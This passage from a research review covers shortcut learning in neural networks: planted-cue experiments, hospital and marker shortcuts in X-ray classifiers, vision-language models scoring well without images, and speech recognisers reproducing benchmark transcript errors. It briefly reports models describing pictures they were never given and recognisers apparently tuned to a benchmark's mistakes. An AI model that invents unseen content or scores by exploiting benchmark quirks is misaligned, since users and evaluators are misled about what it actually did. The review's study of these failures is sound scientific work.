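They explain the order by the complexity of the cues, which they estimated as the smallest number of weights that a ResNet needed to learn each one with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation was still not learned with 273,000. Their argument is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones. In earlier theoretical work, the probability that random weights produce a rule $f$ is at most roughly

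$$2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the rule's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $a$ positive. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so Scimeca and colleagues also tested how far they could move a trained network's weights before retraining changed the cue it used. Networks that used colour returned to colour even from far away, whereas networks that had used the other cues increasingly switched to it.

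The number of weights is partly just another measure of how hard a cue is for a ResNet to learn, so it unsurprisingly predicts what a ResNet learns. It is more informative that colour was also the dominant cue in the two other designs.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two cues each predicted the label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This preference could be predicted before training, because a simple decoder recovered colour most easily from a network with random weights, followed by shape and then texture.

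### Ease against reliability

A model can rely more on an easy cue than a hard one even when the easy cue is right less often. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy cue that a weighted sum of the digits could extract. The second half contained a hard cue that depended on a combination of digits, none of which predicted the label alone. The hard cue was right 90% of the time throughout the experiment. The networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time. A network that followed the easy cue whenever the two conflicted would score 80%, although 90% was possible.

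A decoder could recover the easy cue from a network's activity fairly accurately even when that cue didn't predict the label, but it could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Finding an easy cue in a network's activity is therefore especially weak evidence that the network relies on it.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these two factors predictivity and availability, and varies them independently. Its theoretical analysis indicates that a bias towards available cues is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), but not in a linear network. This suggests that slower learning of the second cue, which also occurs in the logistic regression, does not by itself cause lasting neglect of that cue.

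A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that availability, by the paper's own measure, rose as the correlation grew stronger.

### When a cue becomes reliable

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether a cue's reliability early in training affects later reliance on it. In their most natural-looking test, they laid one of ten textures over each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The texture matched the class with probability $p$, so the information it carried about the class was

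$$I = \log_2 10 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{9}$$

This is zero bits when $p$ is 10%, which is chance, and 3.32 bits when $p$ is 100%.

They first took seven ways of representing a picture, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The table gives the average results. Its second column shows accuracy on new pictures in which texture was as reliable as in training, and its last two columns describe answers to conflict pictures.

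| Texture matched class in training | Accuracy at the same match rate | Answers naming the object | Answers naming the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, with degraded pictures | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Most of the shift to texture came as the share of pictures whose texture matched their class rose from 75% to 100%, even though texture already carried 1.72 bits at 75%, about half the maximum. This is probably because a classifier that followed texture would still get a quarter of the pictures wrong at 75%, but none at 100%.

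The classifiers in the second and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but the one in the second row named the object nine times as often when the cues conflicted. The difference was even larger for two classifiers trained on one vision transformer's features, which had accuracies of 89.4% and 89.1% but named the object in 72.5% and 3.7% of answers. Each classifier's test had its own match rate, so the accuracies were not measured on identical pictures. Still, the results show that classifiers trained on the same features can score equally well on their own tests while relying on different cues.

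The degraded pictures also help interpret the simulated infancy in the previous section, where blur and low contrast early in training made networks rely more on shape. In Park and colleagues' experiment, degrading the pictures did not help because texture still predicted the class. It may also have hidden the objects more than the texture. Classifiers trained on degraded pictures recognised only 12.9% of objects after the overlay was removed, compared with 35.6% for those trained on clear pictures with equally reliable textures. Degradation probably helps only if it makes the shortcut less useful relative to the intended cue.

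The evidence is mixed on whether early training has a lasting effect on which cue a network uses. On artificial pictures with four shapes and four textures, a small network with ordinary training named the shape in only 5.6% of conflicts between the two. When its training began with random textures, it named the shape in 81.2%, with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the benefit disappeared quickly, and the most recent training data mattered much more than the earliest. Networks trained with chance-level textures named the object in 30.5% of conflicts and the texture in 6.8%. After one pass through pictures in which texture was a good predictor, they named the object in 4.7% and the texture in 82.7%, and after 48 passes they always named the texture.

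Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled cues of this kind. Their overlays were artificial. The classifiers trained on fixed features show how easily someone can add a shortcut to a pretrained network, but they don't show which cues that network originally learned. Park and colleagues recommend keeping shortcuts unreliable throughout training, because doing so only at the beginning gave no lasting protection.

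### Planting cues in large pretrained models

Researchers can also plant cues when they train a large model further, although they don't control everything it learned earlier. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was right. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually required a search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference from a web index.

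They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag. In a set of school-level problems, it searched the web on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without, although searching did not help. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the extra searching. Another planted cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, did reduce accuracy on the same problems, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

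Planting programming tags on the mathematics problems did not make the model run needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. With only two tasks, it is hard to know how widely this explanation applies. The tag's meaning also mattered, since programming tags planted on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Needless searches almost disappeared when a second language model judged each use of a tool and training penalised the unnecessary ones.

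*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) fine-tuned vision models on pictures with planted cues. Earlier layers typically encoded the planted cue, and later layers typically lost the intended one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to write out arithmetic step by step. Some problems contained a number directly correlated with the answer, and on those the models relied more on skipping steps.

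### People given the same planted cues

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and networks the same new objects to learn. Each object was made of coloured patches arranged in five segments, and belonged to one of five categories. Both the object's shape, meaning the arrangement of its segments, and a second cue predicted its category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

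Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each and were told after each answer whether it was right. Between blocks of training, they labelled new pictures that had both cues, conflicting cues, only the shape or only the other cue. The main network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs.

People and the network both did well when both cues were present, but they used different cues. In the patch, segment and size experiments, people relied on shape and scored between 20% and 24% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. The network did better with the other cue than with shape. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures, which made the other cue more reliable than shape. The network now relied on that cue almost exclusively, while people kept using shape and still learned nothing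 detectable about the other cue.

Whole-object colour was the exception. On average, people seemed to use both colour and shape, but 12 of them mainly used shape and 13 mainly used colour. Like the networks, they tended to settle on one cue when either would work. When shape became less reliable, only 7 still used it. So people can learn a cue other than shape, and their choice can depend on how reliable the cue is.

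Earlier experience could explain the difference, because people have spent their lives recognising objects by shape. Malhotra and colleagues tried to approximate this experience by starting with a network that had a stronger shape bias from training on stylised pictures. It still switched to the other cue once that cue was more reliable, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers. However, the anagram results in the previous section suggest that this training may not teach a network to use whole shapes, so it is a poor substitute for human experience.

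People also struggled with some cues when there was no shape to distract them. With only one cue to learn, they scored 98.7% for whole-object colour and 52.4% for patch size, but were at chance for segment colour and patch position. The network learned all four. Telling people which cue to use, showing each picture for three seconds and offering more money did not help with segment colour or patch position. An earlier check had shown that people could see a single patch and remember where it was. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that people had trouble remembering and comparing so many details from one picture to the next.

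The people and the network did not learn under equal conditions. The network trained repeatedly on 2,000 pictures until it stopped improving, and Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to a better cue with much more practice, at least for patch size. But the experiment shows that people and a network can learn from the same examples, label similar new ones well, and still rely on different cues.

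### From planted cues to natural data

The order in which networks favour planted cues doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs. In the experiments with simple objects, networks relied on colour much more than on other cues, yet the standard ResNet-50 in the previous section kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale photographs. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified by texture when the two conflicted. These results are compatible because a planted colour identifies the class perfectly, while real cars come in many colours, and because some textures are easier to extract than others. A planted-cue experiment can show that networks ignore cues that are sufficient to identify the class, and can help to explain why, but it can't show which cues a network learned from photographs.

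Natural data also contain cues that nobody has listed. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces chosen so that age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but the three cues together did not account for their perfect scores, so the networks were probably using something else as well. Shortcuts can also make one another harder to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that, on a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, its measure of availability could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

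Researchers can make the test more realistic by selecting photographs so that a natural cue predicts the label. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used both artificial and natural cues. One of its training sets gave each CIFAR-10 class its own colour tint. In another, Skewed-CelebA, all the women were blond and none of the men were, so hair colour predicted gender. Hair colour varies as it does in real photographs, but the researchers control only how often it appears with each label. The photographs of men and women may also differ in make-up, lighting or background, and a network could be using any of these too.

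## Shortcuts found in benchmarks and in use

Shortcuts also get into training data by accident, and researchers then have to find them in a model that already looks accurate. Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where developers often compare models with doctors.

### Recognising the hospital

*CheXNet* (2017) reported that a convolutional network trained on chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could detect pneumonia better than the average practising radiologist. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana.

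They scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower when the two training hospitals were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

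The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Recognising the hospital therefore helps a model to rank a mixed set of X-rays, but not a set from one hospital. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of the other X-rays that come from NIH. Counting ties as half,

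$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the full collection, $a$ is about 91% and $b$ about 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the test X-rays by hospital alone.

A network trained to identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

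To test whether the pneumonia models used this information, Zech and colleagues built five datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
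| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did at the hospitals they had trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. This is in effect a planted-cue experiment with real X-rays. It is better evidence than the original drop in AUC, which could also have come from differences in the hospitals' patients and in how readily they labelled an X-ray as pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays had a pneumonia label.

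None of this refutes CheXNet's comparison with radiologists, because CheXNet learned from NIH data alone, where knowing the hospital is no help. The NIH-only version that Zech and colleagues trained did about as well in Indiana (0.725) as at NIH (0.750). The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, close to its score within Mount Sinai, so it seems to have read lungs as well as before and lost only the advantage of recognising the hospital.

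Training a model on one hospital's X-rays doesn't remove the problem, though. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart perfectly. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the scanner was a cue to the diagnosis.

### Marks outside the lungs

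Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Their training data combined positive X-rays from one source with negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources would predict the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

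Networks trained on these data did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible explanations for the drop, such as model complexity, but simpler models had the same problem. Some of the Spanish patients might have tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

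DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-or-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, because the markers differed in style between the image sources. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Swapping the markers left the lungs unchanged, so the network was relying on the marker. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

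Testing on data from another source revealed the problem in both cases, but a model can pass that test and still use a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from X-rays from either source. If COVID-19 were more common in the same sex in both sources, a model could use sex as a cue and still do well on both. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detected the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

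Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noticed that their skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. Rulers were more common in their pictures of malignant lesions. This observation is weaker evidence than the experiment that exchanged markers, because malignant lesions may differ from benign ones in many ways besides the presence of a ruler.

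### Sentence pairs and the partial-input test

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require both sentences, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that a simple classifier given only the second was right on about 67% of one widely used collection, where guessing would give about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as often using words like "nobody" when they had to write a contradiction.

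In a partial-input test, the researcher withholds part of the input that the task is supposed to require, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether it beats guessing. If it does, the remaining input helps predict the label, so the data contain a shortcut. The test doesn't show that any particular model uses the shortcut. In a task with pairs of sentences, for example, a model that receives both might compare their meanings and ignore the clues in the second.

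A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain a shortcut, because some shortcuts need the whole input. One is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models on pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models that had done well on a standard test did very badly on these pairs. This test puts cues in conflict, so it gives evidence about the models themselves, unlike a partial-input test.

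### Questions about missing pictures

The partial-input test has produced more striking results with questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed all the X-rays from ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small language model on the remaining text. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A model can therefore exceed human accuracy on this benchmark without any visual cue.

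In *MedQA-MM* (2026), another model given no pictures scored 53.75% on medical questions, outscoring seven of the 11 models that received the full input. In the same paper, Qwen3.5-122B, one of the larger models, scored 27.7% from the answer options alone. Adding the question raised this by 26.9 points, and adding the picture instead raised it by 21.2. Adding both raised it by 37.5, less than the two separate gains combined, so the question and the picture were partly redundant cues.

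Researchers can also take a finished model and remove the picture from its input. Asadi and colleagues did this with four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio makes the text seem more useful than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with pictures and tosses a coin without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level $g$ from both scores:

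$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - g}{A_{\text{with}} - g}$$

Counts that Asadi and colleagues give for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, lead to these figures:

| Model | Accuracy without pictures | Accuracy with pictures | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
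| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The text clearly helps all three models, but the pictures gave Gemini 3 Pro most of its advantage over guessing. These counts also conflict with the paper's broader claim that accuracy without pictures was always greater than the gain from adding them, which was 39.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

Smaller models can depend more heavily on pictures. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 32.9% without them. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept only a third of its advantage over chance. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on Japanese medical licensing questions, with and without the picture for each question. The commercial models got many questions right only when they had the picture, while the specialised medical models mostly got the same questions right either way.

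Even with the chance correction, this test shares the usual weakness of cue suppression, which is that a model may rely on the text alone only when the picture is missing. The result also depends on how a model responds to a missing picture. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the pictures from 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without them. Models still generally scored well above chance, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models often described pictures they had not been given. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the researchers told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess.

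Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without its picture. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. All three models had answered the remaining questions incorrectly from the text alone, so the text may mislead them. That makes the cleaned benchmark more like a cue-conflict test than a neutral measure of how well a model uses pictures.

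### Swapping the X-ray

A more direct test changes the picture and keeps the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with current models and yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's, chosen so that the correct answer either stayed the same or reversed. The table shows what percentage of a model's correct answers changed after each kind of swap. An ideal X-ray reader would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

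| Model | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer reversed | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so they depended on the X-ray but not on the diagnosis it showed. The other three models used relevant information in the X-ray, but about half of their initially correct answers stayed the same when the correct answer reversed.

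A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five models in the table. On one part of the test it scored 91.8%, higher than all five except LLaVA-Med. In that part, the finding named in the question was always present, so answering "yes" every time would score 100%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the picture. Blacking out an equal area elsewhere, usually the same place on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. The marked region therefore mattered, but the models often gave the same answer without it.

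None of these models matched people. On 200 cases with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models in the study scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA had learned from that benchmark's training questions, which gave it far more opportunity to find patterns in the wording.

The hospital problem has persisted in networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of ten such networks by de Jong and colleagues. The medical centre that supplied an image could be predicted from the representations of nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy. This only shows that the networks represent the centre, but the evaluation also linked their mistakes to similarities between images from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation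 Models* (2026) found that networks lost less accuracy to shortcuts when their representations reflected biology more strongly than differences between centres.

### Speech recognisers that reproduce a benchmark's mistakes

Some speech recognisers match listeners on standard tests, but a recogniser can also improve its score by learning patterns specific to one benchmark. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 publicly available recognisers on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. About 3% of the words in its official transcripts appear to be wrong. On those words, a recogniser scores higher if it reproduces the mistake than if it writes what the speaker said.

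Lebryk and colleagues found mistakes in the transcripts by looking for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the transcript in the same way. Human annotators had also marked 93% of these corrections in the part they checked. The six recognisers with the best scores, which got 5.4% to 5.8% of words wrong, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes. Those that got 6.5% or more of words wrong reproduced at most 10%. As a rough estimate, reproducing 30% of the mistakes instead of 2% would improve a score by 0.8 points, about the gap between the two groups.

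Many transcripts leave out an opening "Thank you". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* describes a clip in which the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but six of the 11 recognisers left out "Thank you". Five still did so when a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice read the sentence, but only one did when the synthetic voice copied a parliamentary speaker recorded after all the recognisers had been trained.

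The recognisers seem to have identified the benchmark from the sound of the recording. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip, the share of mistakes that Cohere's recogniser reproduced fell from 30% to 6%. Adding speech from another VoxPopuli clip instead made no difference. The speech they were testing was the same each time, so this is good evidence that the recogniser relied on the surrounding sound.

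The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings and counted how often the recognisers wrote them anyway. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the highest rates were about 40%. A recogniser could guess some numbers from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers had a synthetic copy of a new voice read the same VoxPopuli sentences. Two recognisers recovered the missing numbers reliably more often from the original recordings than from the new voice.

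The pattern was less consistent on new parliamentary speeches from June 2026. Cohere's recogniser reproduced 12% of the transcript mistakes, down from 30%, but Microsoft's Phi-4 stayed at 19% and Whisper rose from 2% to 7%. These speeches had different words and mistakes, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with added sound.

It is not clear how the recognisers learned to do this. Some test speakers also appear in VoxPopuli's training data, but the recognisers were no more likely to reproduce mistakes for those speakers than for others. Developers may have chosen the versions that scored best on the benchmark, or the recognisers may have memorised transcripts. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) cites a finding that two thirds of LibriSpeech's test sentences appear in text commonly used to train language models.

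### How common are shortcuts?

One sound case is enough to show that a model can reach human-level accuracy while using an unintended cue. How often this happens can't be estimated by counting published cases, because researchers probably find it easier to publish a surprising failure than a test that found no problem.

Suppose that 10% of models rely on a serious shortcut and that researchers test all of them correctly. If they publish 80% of the tests that find a shortcut and 20% of those that don't, the published share with a shortcut will be

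$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

which is three times the true rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Other shortcuts go unnoticed because nobody tests the model on independent data. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reviewed other studies and found only one that had tested its model on an independent dataset. That model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16%. The other models might have done better or worse, but readers can't tell from their published scores.

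Studies that test a set of models and report every result give a better idea of how common shortcuts are, but only for the models and benchmarks they choose. Lebryk and colleagues chose VoxPopuli partly because its transcripts were known to contain many mistakes, so their figure of six recognisers out of 11 is not an estimate for speech benchmarks in general. Lotfinia and colleagues reduced another source of bias by setting their rule for classifying models before they ran the swaps that reversed the correct answer. When they applied the same rule to X-rays from a second collection, every model fell into the same category.

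## Attribution, probing and intervention

Most of the tests so far change a model's input and record its answers. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also read and alter its internal activity, which they can rarely do with people. Some of these methods show what information a model contains, and others test whether that information affects its answers.

### Probing

To probe a speech model, a researcher plays it labelled recordings, saves the activity of one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict some property of the sound from that activity. The model itself doesn't change.

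In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained two models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, on 960 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. They saved copies at intervals during training and probed all 12 layers of each copy. The table gives the best layer's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe.

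| Property | After 100 updates | HuBERT, end of training | wav2vec 2.0, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch above or below the talker's median | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Boundaries between speech sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Position of the stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Which of 38 speech sounds | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

After 100 updates a model has learned very little, but the probes for pitch and boundaries had already reached most of their final scores. A nearly random network passes on much of the sound it receives, so a high score for an easily measured property is weak evidence that training led the model to use it. Training did build most of the information about the identity of the speech sound. In HuBERT, the best layer for identifying the speech sound also moved from the fifth to the ninth when a second stage of training, which starts afresh, gave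 the model new targets. A simpler linear probe showed the same shift, so the flexibility of the main probe did not cause it.

The pitch results resemble compensation. Absolute pitch was easiest to recover from the first layer, and pitch relative to the talker's range from the middle layers. The probe was tested on new talkers, so it could not have memorised their ranges. McMurray and Jongman's classifier needed relative values like these to match listeners. But finding relative pitch in a layer does not show that the model uses it to identify consonants. Neither model identifies anything at this stage, and a recogniser built on top of one could ignore the pitch.

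Suppose that a layer stores voice onset time $V$ and onset pitch $F$ as two separate numbers, and that the log-odds of answering "pier" are

$$3V + 0F$$

A probe can recover the pitch perfectly, although no change in $F$ will ever change the answer.

Redundant cues cause another problem, because a probe for one cue can succeed by using information about the other. Suppose the layer stores only whether the voice onset time is long or short, and that on 90% of syllables in natural recordings, a long onset time occurs with high pitch and a short one with low pitch. A probe trained to classify pitch as high or low will score 90%, but it will be wrong on every syllable where the two cues conflict. A probe therefore needs controlled stimuli as much as a listening test does, but Tanibata and colleagues used ordinary read speech.

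### Attribution

Attribution starts from an answer and gives each part of the input a score for its influence. Two common ways of calculating the score are

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad a_R = f(x) - f(x_{-R})$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's score for its answer to input $x$. The first is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel $i$ changes very slightly. The second is occlusion, which covers region $R$, for example with a grey square, and measures how far the score falls. Repeating either calculation across a photograph of a cat produces a map of the parts that mattered.

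Occlusion and gradients can both miss a cue that the model uses. If either the ears or the tail is enough for the model to answer "cat", covering only one doesn't change the output, and occlusion gives both a score of zero. Gradients can be misleadingly small when the model is very confident. The earlier model, which adds twice its shape cue to three times its texture cue, gives an ordinary picture a score of 5. If the logistic function converts this score into a probability, the result is 99.3%. The gradient of that probability is only 0.02 for texture and 0.013 for shape, although the model's answer depends entirely on these two cues. The gradient of the score itself is 3 for texture and 2 for shape, so the result depends on which output is used.

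A map also shows where a cue is rather than what it is. A bright patch on the cat's ear could mean that the network used the ear's outline, its fur or its colour.

Saliency maps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting at the final layer and working back. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the network loses it. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an answer back to the pixels, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They still showed a crisp outline of the object, much as an edge detector would. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods gave similar maps for these networks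 and for properly trained ones.

Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it reveals the model's cues. Researchers can test this by planting cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on pictures with planted shortcuts and checked whether several kinds of explanation exposed them. The explanations worked poorly when the person using them did not know which shortcut to look for. A blurred background was especially hard to detect, presumably because it has no object for a map to highlight. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that did not rely on it.

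The false alarms are a reason to treat an attribution map as a suggestion about what to test next. If the map highlights the marker in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can swap the marker and see whether the model's diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

### Maps from people and networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) used attribution to compare which parts of a picture networks and people use to recognise an object. The human maps came from games in which players marked the parts that would help a partner recognise the object. The researchers computed gradient maps of the same pictures for 84 networks trained on ImageNet and correlated them with the human maps. The maps from more accurate networks matched the human maps less closely.

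A network can be highly accurate without diverging from people. When Fel and colleagues added a training term that rewarded a network for human-like gradient maps, both its accuracy and its agreement with people improved.

The low agreement is hard to interpret by itself because the two kinds of map measure different things. A player marks what seems useful for someone else, while a gradient measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in single pixels. The trend is stronger evidence, since the researchers measured every network in the same way. But newer networks also have different designs, and some designs may produce patchier gradients regardless of the cues the networks use. Even perfect agreement would not show which property of the marked region the person and the network had each used.

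*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar trend with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their activity became worse at predicting the recordings. This conflicts with the pattern that Yamins and Nayebi set out to explain, in which networks that perform better also predict the brain better. That pattern may hold only up to a certain accuracy, and networks may exceed that accuracy by using cues that brains don't use.

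### Classification images

A fairer comparison would put people and models through the same procedure. Classification images allow this because they require only inputs and answers. The experimenter adds new random noise to the stimulus on every trial and records it. By chance, the noise sometimes resembles a cue to one of the answers and pushes the observer towards that answer. Over thousands of trials, a regression of the answers on the noise shows which regions of the stimulus influence the observer.

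For the nonsense words "aba" and "ada", the regression is

$$P(\text{"aba"}) = \Phi\Big(s_k + \sum_j \beta_j N_j\Big)$$

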